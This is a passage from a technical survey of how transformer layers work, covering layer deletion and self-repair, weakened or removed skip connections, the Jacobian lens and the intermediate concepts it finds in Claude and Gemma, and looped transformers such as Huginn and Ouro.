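Neither study compares these losses with the effect of the same deletions on perplexity. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) come closest to this comparison in *Transformer Layers as Painters*. They skipped, reversed and shuffled the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, and also ran them in parallel. Their benchmarks include LAMBADA, a word prediction task that they consider closest to the model's training. Under most of the changes, scores fell fastest on grade-school math and science exam questions. When they ran the middle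 layers in parallel and averaged the results, scores declined gradually on every benchmark except the math problems. Reasoning therefore suffered more than word prediction, at least in this model.

### Self-repair

Later layers may change their outputs when an earlier layer is deleted, so a harmless deletion doesn't prove that the deleted layer did nothing. To measure these changes, researchers compare a component's direct effect on a token's score, through the unembedding alone, with its total effect, which includes the changes in later components. One would expect an important component's total effect to be at least as large as its direct effect, since removing it also deprives later components of an input.

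McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that later layers can partly compensate for a disrupted attention layer. They gave Google DeepMind's 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. For most layers, the score of the model's preferred token fell by less than the direct effect, which is the drop that would occur if later layers' outputs stayed the same. Compensation was strongest for the middle layers, where later layers offset about 70% of the loss.

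The compensation came from two sources. In some cases, a later attention layer contributed more than usual to the same token. Late feed-forward parts, which normally lower the leading token's score, also lowered it less. For example, if an attention layer adds 1 to a token's score and a later feed-forward part responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the attention layer removes both contributions, and the score falls by only 0.3. By the usual measure, 0.7 has been repaired, although no other component does what the removed layer did.

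Earlier researchers had suspected that models develop backups because of dropout, a training method that switches off random units and so encourages redundancy. McGrath and colleagues found backups in a model trained without dropout, so dropout is not a necessary cause.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 is removed and the score falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, across models of several families and sizes. The amount varied widely from token to token, and they found no single percentage that describes it. Sometimes the score rose after a useful head was removed.

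Part of it comes from the final normalization. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so normalization divides the remaining contributions by a smaller number and amplifies them. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the removal, and later components stay the same, the score changes by

$$\Delta\text{score} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

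Suppose a token has a score of 15, of which one head contributed 0.5, and removing that head shrinks the divisor so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The amplification adds 0.30 and the loss of the head subtracts 0.51, so the score falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the head's effect.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, on average across many layers, for the tokens where the head matters most. Elsewhere they give roughly the same figure as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. In the earlier example, 30% of the direct effect would be 0.15, or half of the repair. They describe the figure as a rough indication. It can't be subtracted from McGrath and colleagues' 70%, because that figure concerns whole layers in another model.

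Much of the remaining repair came from a few feed-forward units, many of which normally cancel part of what the head writes. The units involved varied with the prompt.

Rushing and Nanda argue that iterative inference would make self-repair unsurprising. If several heads can do a task, and each acts only when the task still needs doing, a later head will do it when an earlier one is missing. They found heads that behave this way. One head in GPT-2 Medium contributed less when they added three times its own output to the stream it receives. Certain other late heads copy a name from earlier in the text only when the usual heads haven't already copied it. These late heads started copying when the researchers gave them the stream that the usual heads receive.

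Other heads don't fit this pattern because they don't seem to have backups. Rushing and Nanda mention heads that attend to the previous token and *induction heads*, which continue sequences that have appeared before. Self-repair through normalization or missing cancellation would also occur in a model with no running guess.

### Four explanations for the same tolerance

A network can tolerate the loss of a block for at least four reasons. The blocks may all perform the same refinement, so that leaving one out only stops the process a little early. They may make separate contributions, as in the ensemble reading. They may be redundant, with one block ready to do another's job. Or the block may be close to the identity and do very little. These explanations predict different results for more drastic changes:

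| Middle blocks | Delete one | Delete several | Replace several with copies of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same refinement step | Small loss | Gradual loss | Small loss |
| Separate contributions | Small loss | Gradual loss | Large loss |
| Redundant backups | Little loss | Sharp loss once the backups go | Little loss if the copy can do the job |
| Close to the identity | Little loss | Little loss | Little loss |

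The copying test best separates these explanations. Sun, Pickett and colleagues replaced a run of middle layers in Llama 2 7B with copies of the center layer. This was by far the most harmful change they tried, and performance quickly fell to the level of guessing. Skipping the same layers did much less damage. These results are hard to explain if the layers share a refinement step or are close to the identity, but they fit well with layers making separate contributions. The test is imperfect because a layer that writes roughly the same vector each time will, after ten passes, have added a vector far longer than any the later layers normally receive. A true refinement step would avoid this by writing less as the error shrinks.

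The order of the layers matters to some extent. Sun, Pickett and colleagues found that running the middle layers in random order did less harm than reversing them, and that both did less harm than skipping them. So the layers still contribute something useful when they run in the wrong place. *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, a 2025 study of this loose dependence on order, reports that running layers 17 to 27 of a 32-layer model in parallel raised perplexity by 3.1 points. That increase is fairly large; from a starting perplexity of 6, for example, it would add about 0.4 to the loss.

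The steep losses in math suggest that it involves chains of steps in which one layer depends on another's result. Layer 23 of Qwen isn't interchangeable with other refining layers, and it can't be close to the identity in any sense that matters for math. The first layer is a different kind of exception because every model tested also depends on it for ordinary text.

Some layers may still pass their input on almost unchanged, such as the deeper Llama layers whose removal barely affected any task. But Csordás and colleagues found that the late layers of Llama 3.1 70B matter for the output while having little effect on one another. Layers that contribute separately to the output would explain this finding better than layers that do nothing.

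None of these experiments tests the weak reading directly, because they measure the final output and not the latent predictions at intermediate layers. Independent contributions can improve the prediction at every step, as they did in the toy model with four tokens, so ruling out a shared refinement step does not rule out the weak or middle reading.

### Weakening the skip connection with depth

Instead of removing the block, one can weaken the path around it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, in *Residual Connections Harm Generative Representation Learning*, a paper for the 2026 CVPR computer vision conference, argue that skip connections keep feeding shallow details of the input into deep layers, where abstract features should form. Like Lys and colleagues, they multiply the old stream by a factor $\alpha$ when they add an update, but their factor shrinks with depth:

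$$\alpha_l = 1 - (1-\alpha_{\min})\frac{l}{L},$$

so the weight of the skip connection falls steadily from 1 near the input to $\alpha_{\min}$ at the last of $L$ layers. With 12 layers, two skip connections per layer and $\alpha_{\min} = 0.6$, only about 0.2% of the original input vector reaches the end by the direct path.

The main test used a masked autoencoder, a transformer that learns from images by filling in hidden parts. It measured how well simple classifiers could sort ImageNet photographs using the network's features, without training the network further. Weakening the skip connection raised accuracy from 67.8% to 72.7% for a linear classifier, and from 27.4% to 63.9% for one that compares each image with its nearest neighbors. When the whole network was retrained for classification, however, the weaker connection slightly reduced accuracy, from 83.6% to 82.9%.

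The method also needs extra connections from the encoder to the decoder, the part that reconstructs the image, so that details can bypass the encoder's deep layers. Without them, the linear classifier's accuracy on a smaller set of images fell by 22.1 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues also tested both changes in an image generator. The extra connections alone improved the standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, from 17.2 to 16.5. Weakening the skip connections as well brought it to 11.8, so most of the gain came from the weakening. Training became unstable when $\alpha_{\min}$ was 0.4 or less.

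In a pre-norm transformer, this rule is less of a departure from ordinary residual networks than it looks. Let $P_l$ be the product of all the factors $\alpha$ before block $l$, and define a rescaled stream $\tilde h_l = h_l/P_l$. Because normalization ignores the length of its input, the rule becomes

$$\tilde h_{l+1} = \tilde h_l + \frac{1}{P_{l+1}}\,F_l\big(\mathrm{LN}(\tilde h_l)\big).$$

This is a network with full-strength skip connections whose updates are multiplied by a factor that grows with depth. Weakening the skip connection therefore makes late updates larger relative to the stream, which should help according to the curse of depth account. Unless $\alpha = 0$, the residual stream is still a running sum, and deleting a block is as well defined as before.

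The results come from image models, whose training task requires fine detail that a classifier doesn't need. There is less reason for a language model to discard its input this way, and Lys and colleagues got only small gains from weakening skip connections in theirs.

### Training transformers without skip connections

Removing skip connections from a standard transformer makes it untrainable. In *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts* (2023), the training loss of such a model stalled at about 7.5. The failure comes mainly from removing the skip connections around attention. In *Key and Value Weights Are Probably All You Need* (2025), vision transformers failed to train without these connections, but performed only slightly worse without those around the feed-forward layers.

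The likely reason is that attention takes averages. Suppose two positions each give a weight of 0.75 to themselves and 0.25 to each other. Each layer halves the difference between their vectors, so after ten layers it is about a thousandth of its original size. With a skip connection, each position also keeps its own vector, so the difference survives.

*Deep Transformers without Shortcuts* modified attention to preserve the differences between positions and got deep models to train, though they needed about five times as many steps to match a standard transformer. *Orthogonal Self-Attention* (2026) proposes attention weights that form an orthogonal matrix, which mixes positions without shrinking the differences between them. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) gives another method for training without skip connections. The aim is to make activations easier to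 store at low precision, since they have fewer extreme values when skip connections are removed. The paper also reports that earlier work reached competitive performance by initializing the attention weights carefully, but that very deep models remain hard to train.

At moderate depth, these methods could produce the matched pair of language models suggested earlier for testing lenses, one with skip connections and one without. Deleting one layer at a time from each model would repeat Veit and colleagues' comparison. If skip connections make deletion harmless, the model without them should fail whichever layer is missing, as the plain image network did. Both models would need the same special attention, since it might itself change how much each layer alters its input.

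## Intermediate results that are not guesses about the next token

Deleting certain middle layers removes much of a model's ability to do math, which suggests that later layers depend on something those layers compute. To complete a prompt such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model presumably has to identify the animal before it can give the number. If the model works in steps, its middle layers should represent "spider", which is neither in the prompt nor a sensible next word. They would instead represent rough versions of "8" if every layer refined one running guess.

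The logit lens and the tuned lens are poorly suited to telling these cases apart because both decode a vector as a prediction of the next token. In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the *Jacobian lens* (J-lens), whose target is broader than the next token.

### The Jacobian lens

The J-lens estimates how a small change in an intermediate vector would affect what the model outputs, at the same position or anywhere later in the text. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives, with one entry for the effect of each input coordinate on each output coordinate. Let $h_{l,t}$ be the stream at layer $l$ and position $t$, and $h_{L,t'}$ the final stream vector at position $t'$. The lens averages the Jacobian over positions and prompts,

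$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right],$$

and then decodes with the model's own normalization and unembedding:

$$\mathrm{JLens}(h_l) = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(J_l h_l).$$

Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens each, though with just ten sequences their lens beat the other two at finding intermediate concepts.

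If $J_l$ is the identity matrix, the formula becomes the logit lens. The skip connection explains why the identity is a reasonable first approximation. At a single position, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_l} = (I+F'_{L-1})\cdots(I+F'_l) = I + \sum_{j\ge l}F'_j + \dots,$$

where $F'_j$ is the derivative of update $j$ with respect to the stream. The logit lens keeps only the $I$, which comes from the skip connections. The J-lens adds the average response of the later blocks, the indirect effect that Hewitt accused users of the logit lens of ignoring. For later positions there is no $I$ term, since a vector can reach them only through attention.

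In the three-token toy case where the last block rotates the stream by 90 degrees, $J_l$ is that rotation, and the J-lens gives token A its correct probability of 0.67. In the case where the last block adds (0, 2) to the stream on every input, the derivative of this constant is zero, so $J_l$ omits it and the J-lens underrates token B just as the logit lens does.

Averaging over contexts can also make the J-lens inaccurate for a particular context. One toy block responded to the second coordinate only above a threshold, with a slope of 10. If a fifth of all contexts are above the threshold, the average slope is 2. For the stream (1, 0.2), the J-lens then gives B a probability of 0.37, compared with 0.28 from the logit lens and a true probability of 0.52.

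### Concepts in the middle layers

Gurnee and colleagues number the layers of Anthropic's Claude models from 0 to 100, regardless of how many there are. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, J-lens readings were noisy until about layer 38. From there to layer 92, they often corresponded to concepts that were neither the current token nor the next one. In the last few layers, the readings shifted to the next token.

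In one experiment, a prompt told the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. The model wrote only the sentence. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top readings changed across the layers from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven", and in the final layers to "edly", the rest of the word. Without this instruction, the target concepts almost never appeared in the readings.

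Across many texts, the J-lens's top tokens rarely included the model's next token in the early layers, included it slightly more often in the middle layers, and included it far more often in the last few. In the middle layers, the top-ranked concept also tended to stay the same over neighboring positions, whereas a guess about the next token would have to change at almost every position.

Claude Opus 4.5 showed a longer sequence on the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it correctly answered with 49. The intermediate results are 21 and 42. All three numbers started to rise in the ranking together but separated around layer 71. 21 reached the top first, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. Gurnee and colleagues checked this order by replacing activations with those from other runs, and found that the intermediate results affected the answer at the same depths.

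This is hard to reconcile with Csordás and colleagues' finding that the late layers of Llama 3.1 70B work largely independently of one another. But the two results come from different models, and they averaged over whole math problems, while the calculation above comes from a single prompt that requires three operations before the next token.

### Swapping one concept for another

A concept can be readable from the stream without being used in the computation. Each token has a J-lens direction, which is its row in the matrix $W_U J_l$. To test whether the model used the concept it had represented, Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the stream lay along the directions for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two amounts, and let the model continue. They left everything at right angles to both directions unchanged. The model's answer to the question about legs changed from 8 to 6.

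They repeated the test on 50 factual questions with one unstated intermediate step, replacing the intermediate concept with a random one of the same kind. The model's top answer changed to fit the new concept in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The same edits along logit lens or tuned lens directions worked less often in all three models.

Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer. This suggests that the edit doesn't change the answer directly through an overlap between the directions for "spider" and "8", since both swaps should then work at the same depth.

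One example that involves planning is a rhyming couplet whose first line is "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the model ended that line with "coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the edit also changed the word before the rhyme.

Such edits often fail. In a broader test, the researchers used the same edit for several questions, such as replacing France with China in questions about the capital, language and continent. Only 76 of 192 edits produced the right new answer, rising to 101 when the edits were made at double strength. Edits worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Most failed edits were ones where the original concept was weakly present along its J-lens direction, so the model may store some concepts along other directions or compute with them in another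 way.

### A two-step question, layer by layer

*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) tested the method independently on Gemma-3-4B-it, an open Google model with 34 layers. One of its prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The table gives the J-lens readings at two positions.

| Layers | At "Dallas" | At the last word, "is" |
|---|---|---|
| 6–22 | "Dallas" first, "Texas" among the top words | Nothing clear, then words such as "federal" and "city" |
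| 23–24 | The same | "Texas" enters the top five |
| 25 | The same | "Texas" first |
| 26–30 | "Texas" first from layer 28 | "Dallas" first, "Austin" enters the top five |
| 31–34 | "Texas" at times, then a comma | "Austin" first |

At "Dallas", the model predicts a comma as the next token, so "Texas" is an intermediate result rather than an early guess at the output. Across 25 such questions about US cities, the J-lens ranked the state among its top five from a median of layer 7, while the logit lens did so only from layer 22.

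Replacing the "Texas" direction with the "California" direction at the word "Dallas" in layer 21 changed the answer from "Austin" (92% probability) to "Sacramento" (89%). The edit was stronger than a plain swap because it added four times as much of the new direction as it removed of the old one. It redirected the answer in 92% of 40 pairs of US questions and 98% of pairs about cities in other countries, while random edits never did.

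Swapping the state at the last word produced the new capital in at most 8% of the US pairs, even though "Texas" also appears before "Austin" there, which looks like the same chain of reasoning. On the Dallas question, the model answered "California" instead of the new capital.

To find out where the model uses the state, Zahedi and colleagues took a run of the same question about Oakland and copied single vectors from it into the run about Dallas. Up to layer 24, copying the vector at the city changed the answer, while copying the one at the last word had no effect. From layer 25, only copying the vector at the last word changed the answer. The model therefore used the state at the "Dallas" position, and by layer 25 attention had moved the information needed for the answer to the last word.

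This suggests that "Texas" has two roles in one pass through the network. At "Dallas", it is a step towards the answer. At the last word, it may be a competing guess that "Austin" later replaces, as iterative inference would predict. The model's errors support this reading. It answered only 25 of 46 US questions correctly, and in most of its errors on the US and world questions, it gave the state or country instead of the capital, or repeated the city.

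The questions about other countries also show that order of appearance is weak evidence. At the last word, the capital appeared no later than the country in 77% of cases. Zahedi and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has memorized which capital goes with each city. But swapping the country at the city's position redirected nearly all of these answers, which is hard to explain if the model skips the country. Perhaps attention didn't copy the country to the last word.

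### Why the tuned lens skips ahead

Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to the multi-step question for which the tuned lens showed the answer from layer 38 onward. The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then the answer, "red".

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, which explains much of this difference. Suppose that output gives "red" a probability of 0.9. A reading with 0.8 on "Mars" and 0.1 on "red" then has a loss of 2.9 bits from the word "red" alone, compared with 0.2 bits for a reading with 0.8 on "red". An intermediate step counts as an error, so training removes it from the reading wherever an affine map can find a clue to the answer. "Mars" still appeared in the tuned lens's reading at some layers, but lower in the ranking.

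The J-lens also includes effects on later tokens. A vector that represents Mars often leads a model to write "Mars" at some point, even if the next word is different. The J-lens uses derivatives instead of correlations. If two coordinates always rise together but the later blocks use only one of them, a fitted decoder can read the answer from either, while the derivative for the unused coordinate is zero. Barez and colleagues also warn that the tuned lens's fitted map may hide intermediate steps.

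In a test on six kinds of prompt with known intermediate concepts, the J-lens recovered more concepts than the other lenses on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was small on two kinds, including the two-step questions. The tuned lens recovered the fewest, and almost none where the next token was only a period or a line break.

The tuned lens was best at predicting the model's next token, while the J-lens did worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. The J-lens isn't designed to measure the model's running guess, so a poor match between its results and the model's output is not evidence against the weak reading of iterative inference.

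### How much of the stream these concepts account for

At any one position in the middle layers, about 25 J-lens directions were typically active above chance, and together they explained less than 10% of the variance of the stream. These directions still had a large effect on two-step reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues built a representation of each intermediate concept without the J-lens, by averaging the stream over prompts that imply the concept. They then split it into the part that a few J-lens directions could express and the remainder. Swapping the first part, which had 10% to 15% of the variance, changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28%, and in 6% when the researchers also held the J-lens part at its original value.

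They also removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position over a range of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to output. With the widest range, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. At most positions in ordinary text, the next-token prediction changed much less, and scores on multiple-choice exams barely changed. Accuracy on math problems fell less when the model could write out its steps.

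In another test, replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the model's answer when it had to name the language of a passage or a famous author who wrote in that language. When asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish.

Most next-token predictions thus seem to need little of what the J-lens reads. This helps explain how a model can work through explicit steps on some questions while its average loss on ordinary text falls steadily with depth. Gurnee and colleagues found that the features outside the J-lens part mostly concern syntax and bookkeeping, so the other 90% of the variance isn't necessarily a running guess about the next token.

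In *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic compares the J-lens concepts with the contents of conscious access in people, but says the results don't show whether Claude is conscious or feels anything.

### Limits and replications

The J-lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it read "blackmail" as the fragment "black". Gurnee and colleagues built an extension for longer words by averaging the residual stream just before each of about 12,700 words. With it, they could replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven and change the composer's nationality from Russian to German. But like the tuned lens, this version sometimes skipped the intermediate result and gave the answer.

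The noise in the first third of the network could come from the model or from the lens. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to suspect the lens. It shows that if the final state depends only on the decoded vector, and those vectors are normally distributed, the average Jacobian equals the best linear predictor of that state. Otherwise the two can differ. For $f(h) = h^3$ and a normally distributed $h$ with mean 0 and variance 1, the average slope and the slope of the best-fitting line are both 3. If $h$ is always 1 or −1, the average slope is still 3, but the best-fitting line has a slope of 1.

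Even the best linear map misses any curvature. In Qwen3-8B, both errors were larger in layers further from the end. Yan and colleagues also found that a few pairs of positions account for most of the Jacobian's size. Using only the 10% to 20% of positions with the largest effects improved the recovery of intermediate concepts.

Early layers are sometimes readable. In Gemma, "Texas" appeared about a fifth of the way through the layers, and the J-lens ranked a country's name first or second at the name's own position from layer 1 onward. It did much worse on words with many meanings, such as "flat", perhaps because their effect varies with context. Swapping along J-lens directions almost never worked for antonyms or translations, although copying the whole vector usually did.

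The J-lens's advantage over the logit lens depends on the task. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) used both on Minerva-7B to look for answers that the model encoded but did not output. With a cutoff at rank 10, the J-lens detected 25 cases and the logit lens 21. In the four cases where they disagreed, the answer's token ranked 8th or 9th with the J-lens and 17th to 21st with the logit lens.

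Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the work before publication. One reviewer reproduced several of the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, using a lens built from just 25 prompts. On some prompts, however, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, so those prompts give weaker evidence for separate steps. The reviewer attributes most of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens to the inclusion of later tokens, and considers the J-lens better for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

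An attempt to replicate the J-lens results on two small GPT-2 models failed. The J-lens ranked the model's next token worse than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. This doesn't count heavily against the J-lens, because it also predicts the next token poorly in Claude, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. But the J-lens also did worse at predicting the few tokens after the next one, where it should have had an advantage. The test used far fewer text sequences than the original and didn't look for intermediate concepts in multi-step questions, so it leaves open whether small models have such concepts.

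### Steps and refinement in the same network

The intermediate results count against the claim that every layer refines one prediction. Suppose "Texas" has a probability of 0.1 at the last word of the Dallas question, and a block raises its score by 2. This raises the probability of "Texas" to 0.45, cuts every other token's probability by 39%, and increases the readout loss on "Austin" by 0.49. On the middle reading, this update is a step in the wrong direction, even if it is useful elsewhere.

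An intermediate result can also leave the readout almost unchanged. In Gemma, the J-lens and logit lens directions for the same word had an average cosine similarity of 0.06 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 20 and 0.79 at layer 33. A block in the lower half can therefore write "Texas" for later use while hardly affecting the logit lens prediction, so the update neither refines the guess nor makes it worse.

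The steps are compatible with additive updating. A block adds "Texas" to the stream, the skip connections preserve it, and later blocks read it and add what follows from it. In another experiment, Zahedi and colleagues added a word's logit lens direction to the stream at the last position, scaled to the stream's length. From layers 6 to 8 onward, the model output that word in at least 90% of cases. The J-lens direction reached that rate only from layers 22 to 30 onward. A vector already in the output format thus reaches the unembedding largely intact along the direct path, even from early layers. This result qualifies the view of Barez and colleagues that the logit lens is of little use for interventions.

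These results are also consistent with refinement in the last layers, where the three lenses converge in Claude. The weak reading can therefore hold in the upper layers, and on average over ordinary text, even if the middle layers sometimes compute something other than a guess about the next token.

Balef and colleagues see no conflict between specialized components and iterative inference. They use the term *circuit hypothesis* for the idea that components with different roles form distinct computational pathways. The evidence they cite includes neurons that hold particular facts and feed-forward units that suppress repeated tokens. The Dallas question shows how both accounts can apply. Some components retrieve the state at the city's position, and attention moves the result to the last word, where later blocks raise the score of "Austin". These steps form a circuit, and by raising the score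 the later blocks also improve the guess about the next token.

The two accounts are compatible only if iterative inference is read as a limited claim. Any circuit that ends in the right answer improves the prediction at some point, so if that counted as refinement, no circuit could be evidence against iterative inference. One could test the more specific middle reading on questions like these by measuring the readout loss immediately before and after each block that writes an intermediate result. If the loss often stays the same or rises at those blocks, but removing them makes the answer wrong, then they contribute by supplying information to later blocks, not by improving the current guess.

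## Applying the same layers repeatedly

The strong reading of iterative inference claims that successive blocks perform much the same operation. If so, a model should still work when one of them is run again, and it might even improve. After training a 110-layer image network, Jastrzębski and colleagues tested this by running the last of its 54 residual blocks for 20 extra steps. The activations exploded at first, so they scaled down the block's output to keep the extra updates small.

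With this scaling, the loss on training images fell from 0.0012 to 0.0010, but the test loss rose. Accuracy on borderline test images improved from 43% to 53%, but the test set contained only about 51 such images, so the gain was roughly five images. At every extra step, the scaled updates still pointed in a useful direction, against the loss gradient. But the block needed external scaling to keep its updates small, which a true refinement step would not need.

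They also trained networks that shared weights from the start. In each stage, every block from the fifth onward used the same weights, which cut the number of parameters to about a third. This version fitted the training images less well than the ordinary 110-layer network and did worse on validation images than a 38-layer network with as many parameters. Repeating one operation had made the activations explode before training began, so they gave each step its own batch normalization, which rescales features by their mean and spread over a batch of images, with learned gains that start at 0.1.

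| Network | Parameters | Error on CIFAR-10 | Error on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 layers, separate weights | 0.57 million | 6.99% | 29.66% |
| 110 layers, shared weights | 0.57 million | 6.62% | 29.94% |
| 182 layers, shared weights | 0.58 million | 6.97% | 29.33% |
| 110 layers, separate weights | 1.74 million | 6.13% | 27.54% |

For the same number of parameters, reusing layers lowered the error by less than 0.4 percentage points at best, and using separate weights lowered it further. The shared steps weren't fully identical, since each had its own normalization.

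### How a looped transformer works

A looped transformer passes its state through the same layers several times. The idea goes back to the Universal Transformer of 2018, which combined shared layers with a learned rule for when to stop computing (Dau, Khuat and Nguyen, 2026, *Beyond Depth Truncation*). Two language models from 2025, Huginn and Ouro, apply the idea at a larger scale. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) compares the 3.5-billion-parameter Huginn with the 2.6-billion-parameter version of Ouro.

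| | Huginn | Ouro |
|---|---|---|
| Shared layers | 4 in the middle | All 48 |
| Layers that run once | 2 before and 2 after | None |
| Input to each pass | Previous state and the encoded text | Previous pass's output |
| Number of passes | Random in training, free to choose in use | 4, with a learned exit gate |
| Where training applies the loss | After the final layers only | After every pass |

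In Huginn, the first two layers encode the text as a vector $e$ at each position. The state $s_0$ starts as random noise. Each pass joins the state and $e$ into one vector of twice the usual width, and a learned matrix $W$ brings it back to the usual width. The four shared layers, written as $G$, then process the result:

$$s_{t+1} = G\big(W[s_t;\,e]\big).$$

Feeding $e$ in again at every pass is called *input injection*. After the last pass, two more layers turn the state into a prediction. During training, the number of passes varied randomly around a mean of 32, so users can choose how many to run.

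Ouro runs the embedding through all 48 layers four times, feeding the output of each pass into the next without input injection. Because training applied the loss after every pass, the unembedding can decode the residual stream after each one. The exit gate estimates the probability that the model should stop after a given pass.

### Why repeated updates need stronger scaling

At initialization, the updates of $N$ separate layers add up to a sum only about $\sqrt N$ times as long as one of them. When one layer runs $N$ times, its updates tend to point the same way, and the sum grows in proportion to $N$. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-μP*, derive this from a simplified network in which each update is the stream multiplied by a random matrix $M$ and a small number $c$. After $N$ passes,

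$$(I + cM)^N h_0 = h_0 + Nc\,Mh_0 + \dots$$

All $N$ first-order terms are the same vector, $cMh_0$. With separate layers, they would be $N$ different vectors, nearly perpendicular to one another. For a very wide network and a stream of initial length 1, their formulas give these lengths after eight steps:

| Multiplier $c$ | Eight separate layers | One layer run eight times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 | 113.4 |
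| $1/\sqrt8$ | 1.60 | 5.35 |
| $1/8$ | 1.06 | 1.48 |

During training, a change to the shared weights alters all $N$ updates at once, so its effects on the final stream also add up. The theory therefore multiplies each update by $1/N$ and leaves the learning rate unchanged, whereas separate layers need a factor of only $1/\sqrt N$.

The prediction held in language models with 12, 24 or 48 distinct layers and up to eight passes through them. With the factor $1/N$, the best learning rate was the same for every number of passes. In the 12-layer models without a factor, the best learning rate fell by 40% between one and eight passes, and higher learning rates made training diverge. The factor $1/N$ also gave a lower loss than the three alternatives tested whenever the model made more than one pass.

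*Loopback Transformer* (2026) addresses the same accumulation differently. Ouyang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Loopback Transformer*, store each layer's update separately and rebuild the stream after every layer as a weighted sum,

$$h_{s+1} = h_0 + \sum_{i\le s} c_{s,i}\,\delta_i,$$

where $h_0$ is the vector that entered the loop and $\delta_i$ is the update from the $i$-th layer run. At the end of each pass, the default weights of all updates so far shrink by a fixed factor. With a factor of 0.5, the updates from the latest of three passes would have a weight of 0.5, and the earlier ones 0.25 and 0.125. Their total therefore stays bounded however many passes the model runs. An attention step then shifts weight between updates according to their content, without changing the total.

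Loopback reached a lower validation loss than ordinary transformers of equal depth at five sizes from 191 million to 3 billion parameters, though it used 40% to 75% as many parameters outside the embedding and unembedding. In the two smaller models tested, removing the shrinking raised the loss by 0.043 and 0.034, while removing the attention step raised it by only 0.003 in each, so most of the benefit over simple accumulation comes from limiting old updates.

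Loopback models also degrade less than plain looped models when run for more passes than they were trained with. Running the smallest Loopback model for eight passes instead of the four used in training raised its loss by 0.060, while the same change raised a plain looped model's loss by 0.454. Sharing weights during training therefore does not by itself produce a refinement step that remains useful over additional passes.

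### Whether the passes settle

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, tested whether the state stops changing if a model keeps looping. On grade-school math problems, they ran 128 passes of four looped models: Huginn, Parcae, a 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro, and a Llama model that other researchers had converted to loop its middle layers. The state settled quickly in every model except Ouro, where it kept drifting.

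The layers in a loop can still change the state after the loop has settled. Each layer has its own fixed point, so the state moves through the same cycle of vectors on every pass. If the loop only adds updates to the stream, the updates over one cycle must sum to zero. A layer can therefore write a large update that a later layer removes, rather than every layer making a small correction.

Input injection helps to explain why the states settle. In some designs, one can approximate a pass as

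$$s_{t+1} = A s_t + B e + \text{nonlinear terms}.$$

If the nonlinear terms are negligible, the state settles when the spectral radius of $A$ (the size of its largest eigenvalue) is below 1, because repeatedly applying $A$ then eventually shrinks deviations in every direction. Without injection, the skip connection makes $A$ the identity, which has a spectral radius of 1. The converted Llama had a spectral radius of 0.48. At that rate, less than 3% of a deviation remains after five passes.

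Blayney and colleagues then varied this value directly in small Parcae models trained with up to 16 passes. At 0.25, perplexity stayed stable beyond 16 passes, but at 1, the stream kept growing, perplexity rose, and the attention patterns drifted away from those learned in training. This is good evidence that stability matters for running extra passes, though Blayney and colleagues leave open whether settling helps or restricts reasoning.

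One must also be careful about how one measures settling. In randomly initialized pre-norm models without injection, Blayney and colleagues found that the direction of the stream appeared to converge only because its length grew without limit, which made each new update relatively tiny. This complicates a result from Aleksandrov, Kurmanji and colleagues (2025), in *Abbie*, who compared two ways of looping models with up to 350 million parameters. A model that looped its residual stream directly had not converged after 32 passes. A version with an additional skip connection around the whole loop did settle on the samples tested. But their rule for this version adds the old state to an output that already contains it, so the old state enters twice:

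$$h_{k+1} = 2h_k + \text{updates}.$$

The direction of a growing residual stream will settle regardless of what the layers compute, unless the updates cancel the growth. The model's benchmark scores are more informative. They kept improving with up to eight passes, although training had used only two.

### What Ouro and Huginn compute in each pass

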